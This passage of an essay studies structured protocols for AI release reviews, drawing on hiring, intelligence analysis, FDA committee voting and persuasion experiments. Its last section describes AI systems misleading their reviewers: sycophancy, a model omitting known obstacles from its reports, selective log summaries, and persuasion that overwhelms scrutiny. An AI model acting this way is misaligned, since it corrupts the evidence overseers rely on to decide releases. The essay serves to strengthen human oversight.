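| No score may be below 5 | The lowest is 3 | Hold back |
| The average must be at least 7, with recovery counted three times | 6.5 | Hold back |

Recovery has little effect on the simple average, which would still have been 7.2 if recovery had scored 0. To reverse that decision, reviewers would have to cut the total score by at least five points, for example by marking each of the other five variables down by one. They could spend days debating whether a score should be 8 or 9 without changing the outcome, which is determined by a rule chosen in ten minutes at the start.

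The right scoring rule depends on how the protections work together. Suppose one protection works 90% of the time and another works 30% of the time, independently of each other. If either one can prevent harm alone, harm gets through 7% of the time. If both have to work, it gets through 73% of the time. The average is 60% in both cases, even though the first arrangement is fairly safe and the second is very unsafe. A minimum score makes sense when every protection has to work, but it can be too strict when one protection can substitute for another.

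There is good reason to set a minimum score for recovery, however well the agent does elsewhere. The company would need recovery only if the other protections failed, but the first five scores all rely on the same programme of tests. If those tests missed something, all five scores may be too high, and stopping the agent would be the only protection left.

Minimum scores also hold back safe systems. Suppose each variable has a 5% chance of falling below 5 through scoring error. A safe system would then fail 26% of the time with six variables and 46% of the time with twelve. Rechecking only the low scores would reduce this, but it would leave mistaken high scores in place, as when Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers in its survey. Having several people score every variable separately and using the median would reduce both kinds of error.

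A board using the Mediating Assessments Protocol would discuss the row of scores, including the 3 at the end, without applying any of these rules. Kahneman and colleagues expect this alone to help, because people tend to move serious problems to an appendix as enthusiasm for a deal builds. But with the launch date approaching, the board could still decide that recovery is less important than it had thought. A rule set in advance would make that harder, as it did for the executives in Boulding and colleagues' experiment. As a compromise, the company could set minimum scores for the one or two variables that nothing else can make up for, and leave the rest to the board's judgement. The protocol treats deal-breakers similarly, but here the company would define them before seeing the results.

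### Objections in principle

A fixed list can leave out a new danger. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and a protocol written that spring would probably have had no variable for it either. It might even have made matters worse, because reviewers who have answered every question can easily believe they have considered everything.

Kahneman and colleagues recommend that companies review past decisions and revise their list of assessments. That works for investments, but in safety a company may add a danger to the list only after that danger has hurt someone. The protocol's closing discussion of the whole decision gives people another chance to raise dangers the list omits. LSU-E is less prone to such omissions because it sorts whatever information is available and does not depend on a list of questions.

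The suggestion that forensic examiners may add to their notes but not delete from them would also suit a release review, where reviewers could add a variable at any time but not remove one. Under an averaging rule, though, someone could rescue a weak system by adding a variable on which it scores well. Adding a seventh variable with a score of 10 would raise the invented agent's average from 7.7 to 8. A variable added late should therefore be able to block a release but not count in favor of one.

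Another objection is that people who have already made up their minds can fill in the scores to match. A manager who wants to release the agent and knows that the average must reach 7 can work out which scores to enter. The designers' main answer is to limit what each person knows and can do. Under the Mediating Assessments Protocol, scorers must base each rating only on the facts about that topic. Linear sequential unmasking adds limits on later changes, because documenting a change only makes a possible bias easier to see, as Dror and colleagues acknowledge.

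This answer is weaker for AI companies than for fingerprint laboratories. A laboratory can keep an examiner from learning who the suspect is, but staff at an AI company may have used a model for months before they review it, and they will know if it is the year's most important launch. Delaying the overall judgement helps little if a reviewer formed one before the review began. *Decision-making at the crime scene* makes a similar point about police work, where it remains unclear how to apply LSU-E in practice.

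People may also disagree about what to withhold. Supporters of LSU-E say that irrelevant information should never reach the expert. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), whose own experiment found no benefit from showing such information later, reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders often have little guidance on what is relevant. Release reviewers are in much the same position. The developers' explanation of a failed test may be an excuse or the most important fact in the file. A company can reasonably delay showing reviewers such an explanation, but excluding it would be unwise.

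Finally, a structured process can make a decision seem more authoritative than it is. An average of 7.7 looks like an objective measurement, but people chose the questions, the scale and the rule. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when told that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. They regard this as a benefit, and cite other experiments in which jurors gave less weight to experts who might have been biased. A completed worksheet could help jurors make both judgments, since it records what the expert saw and what she did about it.

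Their reply works only if the procedure makes the expert more accurate. If it does not, the jurors were wrong to trust her more, and a board that trusts a release review because every box is filled in would be making the same mistake. A company can at least show the board all six scores along with the average, the reasons for them and every change reviewers made, so the board can see that the 7.7 average includes a score of 3.

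## Trials and field studies of structured protocols

Researchers have measured the effects of structured procedures in hiring, intelligence analysis and drug approval, with mixed results. Structured job interviews predict later performance better than other ways of choosing staff. Intelligence analysts who used a structured method meant to prevent confirmation bias were no more accurate than colleagues who worked as they liked. When the US Food and Drug Administration's expert committees switched from voting one by one to voting simultaneously, their members disagreed more often, and the drugs they recommended seem to have had fewer unexpected problems. Each study covers only part of a full protocol, and the studies did not all measure the same kind of improvement.

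### Agreement, bias and accuracy

A protocol can make reviewers more consistent with each other, less biased or more accurate. Reviewers are consistent when they give the same system similar scores. They are biased when their errors tend to be in the same direction, and accurate when their scores are close to the right one. More consistency or less bias usually improves accuracy, but a protocol can improve either one and still make reviewers less accurate.

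Suppose a system deserves a safety score of 4 out of 10. A common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared error, which equals the square of the reviewers' average error plus the square of the standard deviation of their scores. The table gives invented figures for four procedures. The last column assumes the company averages the scores of nine reviewers who work independently.

| Procedure | Average error | Standard deviation of scores | Average squared error, one reviewer | Average squared error, mean of nine |
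|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Checklist that leaves out the system's worst fault | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Form that removes the bias but confuses people | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Protocol that works as intended | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

Reviewers using the faulty checklist agree much more than reviewers with no protocol, but their scores are further from the truth. Reviewers using the confusing form have no bias, yet any one of them is less accurate than a reviewer with no protocol. Averaging removes most of the error from the confusing form, because independent errors in different directions largely cancel out, but it does little for the checklist. Bias therefore matters more than disagreement when a company averages many separate scores, while both matter when one executive decides alone.

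### Structured job interviews

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale. Researchers judge an interview by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance at work. A validity of 0 means the scores predict nothing, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Because validity measures accuracy, it is better evidence of the value of structure than how often interviewers agree.

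Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined decades of research on methods of choosing staff. Structured interviews predicted job performance best. But Sackett and colleagues also concluded that researchers had overestimated the validity of most of the leading methods, and lowered the average estimates for those methods by 0.10 to 0.20.

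The overestimates came from a correction for missing data. An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. If it hires the half of its applicants who interviewed best, their interview scores vary much less than those of all applicants (a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1), which makes the interview look less useful than it was. Researchers compensated by raising the correlation between interview scores and job performance, in this case by 67%. In many studies, however, the people interviewed were existing employees whom the company had chosen in some other way. Their scores would have varied nearly as much as those of applicants, so the right correction is generally under 10%. The large correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.50, while the small one would raise it to about 0.33.

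AI companies have the same gap in their data because they learn how a system behaves in public use only if they release it. If reviewers' scores barely predicted which released systems caused trouble, the scores might be worthless, or the reviewers might already have stopped the worst systems. Sackett and colleagues' work shows the risk of assuming the second, more flattering explanation and adjusting the figures to fit it.

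Even a high validity would not reveal a bias that shifts every score by the same amount. If interviewers score every applicant two points too high, the correlation with later performance stays the same. This does not affect an employer who wants the best three of 20 applicants, because their ranking is unchanged, but a release reviewer who scores every system two points too high will let unsafe systems past a fixed limit.

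Comparing structured interviews with ordinary conversations also cannot show which part of the structure produces the effect, because the two differ in several ways at once, including the choice of questions, their order and the scoring scale.

A review of 38 studies comes closer to testing the parts of a structured protocol separately. The review, summarised in an article by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covered ways to reduce implicit bias, mostly about race and gender, in workplaces, courts, hospitals and schools. Changing the decision process reduced bias more reliably than training people to correct themselves. In hiring, people discriminated less by gender when they had to decide how much each criterion mattered before they saw the candidates. Checklists and mandatory steps reduced racial disparities in medicine, and scoring guides reduced racial bias in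 teachers' grading.

The hiring result fits the argument for choosing variables in advance, since an employer who has already said that experience matters most cannot easily downgrade it when a woman has more of it. But these studies are about bias towards social groups, and the same remedies may not work on a reviewer who favours a model because she helped to build it. Most of the studies also measured the effect immediately. A hiring panel can treat men and women equally and still choose the wrong people, and CREST advises organisations to monitor the quality of decisions as well as their fairness.

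### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a structured method to counter confirmation bias, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed it to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already favour. The analyst lists all the possible explanations and all the evidence in a grid and marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. She sets aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well, then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in its favour. She checks how easily a change in her assumptions would overturn the choice and lists future observations that would support or contradict it.

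Some of this would be useful in a release review. For instance, the grid would show that a clean result from an easily recognised test is equally consistent with a safe model and an unsafe one.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. The researchers randomly chose half of them to learn ACH in a half-day session and use it, while the others worked as they liked. All had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. They knew how common each fact was in each tribe and how large the tribes were. Under Bayes' rule, and assuming the 12 facts were independent, the correct answer was a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe.

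| | Used ACH | Worked as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each piece distinguished between the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Took account of the size of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
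| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) overlooked less evidence and thought harder about which evidence mattered, both of which the method is meant to encourage. However, they were less consistent, and they chose the right tribe about as often as analysts who did not use it. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The study had so few analysts that the three-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 27 points in either direction, so it could have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

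The consistency figures are less damning than they look because they cover only the untrained analysts whose notes showed a rule to check, and those analysts may have been more methodical than the rest.

The design of ACH may have made the analysts somewhat less accurate. It gives no instructions for using background rates, such as the size of each tribe, and most analysts who used it ignored them. The Acanda tribe made up 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. The published probabilities imply that someone who ignored those figures would have found the two tribes about equally likely, at roughly a third each, while someone who used them would have found the Conda nearly six times as likely as the Acanda. An untrained analyst who considered the population sizes therefore had an advantage over a trained one who followed the method faithfully.

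However, only five of the 25 analysts chose a tribe by counting the evidence against each one, as ACH requires. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it discards less information. The British defence ministry's handbook also departs from ACH in this way, telling analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each explanation and add up the scores. The experiment therefore measured the effect of teaching analysts ACH and asking them to use it. It cannot show what would happen if they followed every step, but an AI company would face the same gap between its written procedure and what its reviewers do.

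Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave for each tribe. Those who had used ACH broke the rules of probability more often and were marginally less accurate. In a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

The most favourable result comes from a small 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues describe. Among 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias in those who had never worked as analysts but not in those who had, partly because the experienced participants were less biased initially. ACH did not make participants more willing to switch from one explanation to another. Dhami and colleagues also cite an experiment by Convertino and colleagues in which nine groups of three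 used a shared version of ACH. All of the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members held similar beliefs. A release panel whose members agreed from the start could complete the ACH grid together and remain just as confident.

Dhami and colleagues recommend methods with better evidence, including the "consider the opposite" instruction. They also cite a video game that measured players' confirmation bias, explained it and gave them feedback. When Morewedge and colleagues tested the game, one session reduced the bias immediately, and the effect lasted at least two months.

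Structured interviews and ACH both replace an overall impression with separate scores, but structured interviews predict well and ACH does not help, probably because they combine the scores differently. An average of interview ratings uses all the information the interviewer collected, whereas ACH has analysts ignore the evidence in favour of each explanation and does not account for how likely each one was at the start. A release protocol that counted warnings without considering how serious or reliable each one was would have a similar flaw, and following it might make reviewers feel more rigorous.

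### Choosing evidence one piece at a time

Both protocols in the last section control the order of a review, which often means that reviewers see the evidence piece by piece. Seeing evidence this way can make their choice of what to read next more one-sided.

Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, asked students in Munich whether health insurance should cover alternative medicine. After making a preliminary decision, the students could request up to 16 one-page articles by experts. Half of the articles supported their decision and half opposed it, and a short summary of each showed which side it took. In the first experiment, some students saw all 16 summaries at once, made their choices and then read the articles. Others saw two summaries at a time and read any articles they requested before seeing the next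 two. In the second experiment, students saw the summaries either in one list or one at a time.

| | Supporting articles requested | Opposing articles requested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (36 students), full list | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| First experiment, two summaries at a time | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Second experiment (60 students), full list | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Second experiment, one summary at a time | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

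The students who gradually saw the summaries requested at least as many opposing articles as the students with the full list, but many more supporting ones, so their reading was longer and more one-sided.

The second experiment also separated the effect of seeing summaries one at a time from that of reading each article before choosing the next, since the two usually occur together. Only how the summaries were presented made a clear difference. When students saw the whole list at once, reading as they went along did not increase the bias. In two further experiments, Jonas and colleagues traced the effect to the attention people paid to their earlier decision. Someone who sees a single summary compares it with her earlier decision, which strengthens her commitment, while someone with a full list compares the articles with one another.

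Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2001), in *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe*, found the same difference in another experiment that ruled out an alternative explanation. Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011), in *The process of selective exposure*, argue that the preference for supporting information weakens as a search goes on, though Jonas and colleagues saw no clear trend in their first two experiments. Professional experience may not reduce the bias much. In an earlier experiment cited by Jonas and colleagues, groups of managers from banks and industrial companies were at least as biased as groups of students.

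The topic was a weak choice because nearly all of the students wanted insurance to cover alternative medicine, 31 of 36 in the first experiment and 56 of 60 in the second. The four who disagreed in the second experiment mostly requested articles that opposed their own view, so perhaps students of every opinion found the case for alternative medicine more interesting. Four people are too few to show whether this is true, and it would not explain the difference between the list and the single summaries. Still, a topic that divided the students evenly would have made a better test.

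These experiments measured what people chose to read, not how they judged it. A protocol with mandatory variables removes most of that choice, but reviewers still choose which follow-up tests to order. A reviewer who has begun to trust a model, and who receives proposals for further tests one by one, may approve a long series of tests that the model is likely to pass. The second experiment suggests an easy remedy, which is to have reviewers choose follow-up tests from a complete list. They can still read results in a fixed order.

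A protocol's ban on overall verdicts until the end might also help, since the students' bias grew out of a decision they had already made. But Russo's participants began to lean towards one option without anyone asking them to decide, so the ban may only keep reviewers from announcing a preference they have already formed.

### Voting one by one and voting together

The best evidence from real decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When the FDA is unsure about a new drug or medical device, it can ask a committee of outside experts for a recommendation. The experts read the trial results beforehand, then question the manufacturer and the FDA's staff and discuss the product, often for most of a day. They then vote on questions such as whether the product is safe. The FDA makes the final decision.

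Until the end of July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted in turn. The chair picked someone to begin, and each member announced a vote and the reasons for it in front of those still waiting. According to a 1999 transcript, a member who had to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In its guidance, the FDA noted concerns that voting in turn could compromise the integrity of the result. From August 2007, all members voted at the same time and gave their reasons afterwards. According to *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, members first voted by raising their hands, which still let them glance at one another, and began using electronic buttons a few months later.

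Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from both periods. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one. Experts may agree because the answer is obvious, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to estimate how many had followed earlier voters. They used the simultaneous votes to learn how often members agree without seeing one another's votes, and the exact order of the earlier votes to detect whether members influenced those who voted after them.

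By one estimate, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of votes changed as a result, because most members would have voted the same way anyway. Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular ones (55% against 38%). AI companies that invite outside assessors for a single review should probably get their views in writing before other reviewers share theirs.

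The FDA followed 97% of unanimous committee recommendations and 82% of those from divided committees. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence when the members vote independently. Newham and Midjord estimate that a member's own reading of the evidence is wrong about 20% of the time. Suppose five members vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of being right whether the drug is good or bad. Each yes vote is then four times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, and five yes votes are 1,024 times as likely. If two members vote independently and the other three copy them, five yes votes are only 16 times as likely. An executive who hears that her safety panel was unanimous cannot tell how strong that evidence is unless she knows whether its members voted independently.

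Copying may not fully explain the old committees' agreement. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines the transcripts of 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016 and argues that the new voting system also changed the discussion. A member who expects to hear her colleagues' votes and reasons before giving her own can stay quiet during the discussion, but if everyone votes at once, she has to find out beforehand what the others know.

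The transcripts support this. After the change, members' speaking time became more equal, and the share of questions that they addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The researchers also analyzed the meetings' vocabulary with software that places words of similar meaning close together. They found that it became more varied, by an average of about 3% on each of the software's 100 dimensions. They took this as a sign that members were sharing more diverse information, although a committee can use more varied words without learning anything useful.

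The researchers estimated that the change reduced the chance of a unanimous vote from 45% to 32%, after adjusting for differences between products, committees and questions. They attributed about half the reduction to the broader discussions. The rest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but copying could still account for it.

Unlike most research on group decisions, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also follows what happened to the drugs. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning the FDA requires on a drug's label.

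| | Voting in turn | Voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that the committee recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Drugs approved with a boxed warning that the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

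The committees recommended slightly more of the drugs they considered, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the older drugs had been on the market longer and there was more time for problems to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant, and that analysis was based on just 20 warnings. The estimate for strengthened warnings was a rise, though it was very imprecise.

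Before the reform, 27 of 70 approved drugs (39%) carried a boxed warning from the start, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. When warnings added later are included, the shares are 59% and 57%, so the main difference was in when the warning appeared. Committees that discussed the evidence more thoroughly may have spotted dangers sooner. But FDA staff may also have become more willing to put a warning on a label at the outset, for reasons unrelated to how committee members voted.

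All the committees changed on the same day, so there was no comparison group still using the old system. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same years. The findings on discussion and unanimity held when the analysis was limited to the three years on either side of the change, and when it compared meetings with the same chair. The safety results are too sparse to break down much further, and no one can count the good drugs that committees wrongly rejected.

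After the reform, the committees became less unanimous, but their discussions became broader and their recommendations, if anything, improved. Whatever the reform's effect on safety, this is a good reason not to judge a panel by how often its members agree.

Simultaneous voting also leaves other effects of order in place. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. If members were simply copying each other, later speakers should have joined the majority. However, the analysis excluded unanimous votes, in which copying would have been complete. The result suggests that speaking order matters as well as voting order, and a simultaneous vote after a long discussion comes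 too late to prevent that. Requiring reviewers to write down their scores before any discussion is a stricter rule, which the FDA's reform did not test.

### Which parts have evidence of their own

A full protocol has six parts, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

| Part of a protocol | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variables chosen in advance | Employers set the importance of criteria before seeing candidates | Less gender discrimination |
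| Compulsory answers | Clinicians followed checklists and mandatory steps | Smaller racial disparities |
| Fixed order | People saw irrelevant information later | No benefit in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment |
| Independent scoring | FDA committees voted together, but after a discussion | Less agreement, and possibly earlier warnings |
| Delayed overall judgement | Army interviewers scored six traits before giving a rating | Better predictions, though the traits were new as well |
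| Preset decision rule | Executives committed to a rule before a product launch | Fewer kept a failing product |

The results for the first two parts concern bias towards social groups. The executives with a preset rule made better decisions in an experiment where stopping was always the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule would also have stopped products that deserved to continue. The army interview is the only entry that measured accuracy on both good and bad cases.

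Employers also get more and faster feedback on their decisions than release panels do. An employer may interview hundreds of people for similar jobs and learn within a year or two how well those it hired perform, so it can drop questions that don't predict performance. The FDA's committees are a closer match for a release panel, because they consider unfamiliar products one at a time and may wait years to learn whether they were right. The evidence above draws on 18 years of their meetings and still doesn't settle whether the reform made drugs safer. But the committees' members were outsiders who debated in public and had no career at the company whose product they judged. People who must keep working together have more to lose by dissenting, which could make simultaneous voting more useful to an AI company, or could lead them to vote strategically.

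No AI company makes enough releases to run a conventional trial on them. If 10% of releases were unsafe under the present procedure and a protocol halved that rate, researchers would need about 435 releases under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if every unsafe release were identified.

Researchers could learn much faster from prepared cases. If reviewers find a planted flaw in a safety file 50% of the time without a protocol and 70% of the time with one, about 93 reviews under each procedure would give the same chance of detecting the improvement. The researchers would also have to include files for safe systems. They could test each part of the protocol with a different group to learn whether the fixed order justifies the extra effort. However, prepared cases can only test whether reviewers find the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

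## When the system under review can persuade its reviewers

An AI system can take part in its own review. Reviewers may ask it why it behaved as it did in a test, have it summarise the logs of its own work, or read its arguments that a worrying result is harmless. Part of the evidence for its safety then comes from the system itself, which doesn't happen when reviewers assess a fingerprint or a drug. In recent experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and people who got no feedback followed an AI adviser about as often when it was always wrong as when it was always right. Nobody has run such an experiment on release reviewers. A structured protocol should still give some protection, but several of its parts work only if each question has its own separate evidence.

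### How a system's own account enters a review

A system supplies evidence when it answers reviewers' questions, such as why it deleted a customer's data during a test. It selects evidence when it condenses 10,000 lines of logs into one page. It can also argue about evidence reviewers already have, for example by claiming a test was badly designed. Selection may be the hardest of these to notice, because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

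A system can mislead reviewers without having any aim of its own. Training that rewards users' approval can make its answers more pleasing than accurate, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users' attachment to GPT-4o affected OpenAI's decision to bring it back that August, although the model had not argued for its return. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which could make a reviewer overestimate it, whatever the reason for the omissions.

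Reviewers may not know how persuasive a system is, since OpenAI's framework no longer tracks persuasion. Eight experts surveyed by the research organisation FAR.AI disagreed widely about where AI persuasion would be most dangerous (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, 2026).

### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked with AI systems or human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

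| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced, in points | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were skilled and well prepared. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more if they were more persuasive. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions practising with the AI system that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

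The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

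A release reviewer has more time than these participants and can compare a system's claims with its logs. But if a system gives her 37 reasons why a test result is harmless, she may check five, find them correct, and believe the rest.

The experiments do not show how often persuasion would lead a reviewer to the wrong decision, because most policy questions have no correct answer. The participants were also paid volunteers with no responsibility for the result. The AI systems' lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points, compared with 7.0).

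Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a release decision that a company makes within days of the conversation. It protects a continuation decision months later more, unless the reviewers have been using the system every day.

### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 questions that had correct answers, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Participants said how confident they were in each of their answers, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the adviser was an AI system instructed to argue for a particular answer. It was right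 about all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

| Participants' first answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each question | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
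| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. People who learned the correct answers lost much of their trust in the bad adviser, while those who didn't showed no sign of trusting it less. The first two rows come from experiments run at different times, but the last two come from a single experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned who received feedback.

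Release reviewers seldom get feedback this quickly, and they may get none at all about a system they held back.

Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. The 67% figure is for people who had been about 95% sure of a correct answer and gave it up because the adviser had been right four times before. If a system is truthful about everything reviewers can check, they may also believe a claim they have no way to check. Recchia and colleagues' concern about implicit consultancy is the same problem applied to a model's claim to be aligned.

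People with some knowledge resisted falsehoods better. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that an AI adviser would persuade 82% of people who were correct but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were correct and 90% confident. However, participants who said they knew more about a subject were not measurably harder to persuade, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking were only slightly harder to persuade.

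Participants also could not tell why the adviser was wrong. They thought it was about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. A release reviewer would need to know which it was, because a mistake about one test may affect only that test, while a deliberate falsehood casts doubt on everything else the system has reported.

Most of the participants were students, and those in the first three experiments earned nothing for correct answers. Conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute. Professionals who can check an answer should do better, although Recchia and colleagues' participants did not outperform the model even with time to research.

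### A debate read in a fixed order

Reviewers could hear from a second AI system that argues against the first. AI safety researchers call this method debate. They hope it will help people judge questions they could not answer alone, since a false claim should be harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for faults. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a debater argues can influence the verdict regardless of who is right.

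Each of 369 people judged one debate about a detective story. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. The judges never saw the story and relied on six turns of argument. Before giving a verdict, they had to open the turns in order, wait for a countdown on each, and mark each as read. A correct verdict earned a $0.50 bonus.

In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, using one of four styles such as excessive length or unnecessary jargon. They kept the facts of the story the same and used the styles equally often for the side accusing the guilty suspect and the side accusing the innocent one. When the side that spoke first used one of these styles, 67% of judges chose that side, compared with 50% when the other side used one. On average, a style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used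 it, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own because too few judges saw each style. The experiment is therefore evidence that style influenced the verdicts, but not that any particular style did.

The figure of 8.6 points may be too high for ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues first showed every rewritten debate to six language models and kept only those where at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. Few arguments in a release review would have been selected this way. But if a company trained a system on its reviewers' verdicts, the training could similarly favour persuasive arguments.

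The judges followed two parts of a structured protocol, a fixed reading order and a delayed verdict, and the rhetoric still influenced them. But the experiment cannot show whether the fixed order changed how much the rhetoric swayed them, because no group was free to read the turns in any order. A full protocol would also have required the judges to score separate questions before reaching a verdict.

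Speaking first may have been an advantage too. Judges chose the side that spoke first 63% of the time when it was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong. But there were only four stories, and in each the same side always spoke first, so those sides may have had the stronger cases. If the advantage is real, a company that lets a system explain its test results before reviewers read the logs gives the system's account an advantage.

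The 88 judges who correctly identified which side used a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the style may have protected them. But they answered the question about style after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

These results don't show that debate is worse than listening to a single system, because no group heard only one side. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which debate helped judges who lacked expertise or information.

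### Parole boards

Parole boards also hear from the person whose release they are considering. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) examined the records of men in Canadian federal prisons. Psychopathic offenders were about two and a half times as likely as others to get conditional release, although they tended to do worse afterwards. Psychopathy includes superficial charm and a readiness to manipulate people, so the researchers suggested that these men were good at persuading parole boards.

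The records show who was released but not what convinced the board. Psychopathic offenders had different criminal histories from the others, and the groups may also have differed in age, sentence or number of hearings. If every hearing had a 30% chance of success, a man with three hearings would have a 66% chance of release, more than twice that of a man with one, even if he were no more persuasive. The study therefore suggests that a persuasive manner can mislead a board, but it cannot measure by how much.

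Job interviews are a more encouraging comparison, because structured interviews predict how well applicants will do the job even though applicants try to make a good impression. But employers get regular feedback on the people they hire, and no applicant can produce hundreds of words of fluent argument in a second.

### When six scores rest on one account

The greatest danger for a structured protocol may be that one persuasive account affects several scores. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a system is safe and gives it a favourable score on each of six questions, each score having a likelihood ratio of two in favour of safety. If the scores are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, and the chance that the system is safe rises to 98%. If all six scores rest on the system's own account, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance is 67%.

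| What the six scores rest on | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent sources | 64 | 98% |
| Three independent sources, and the system's account for the other three scores | 16 | 94% |
| The system's account for all six | 2 | 67% |
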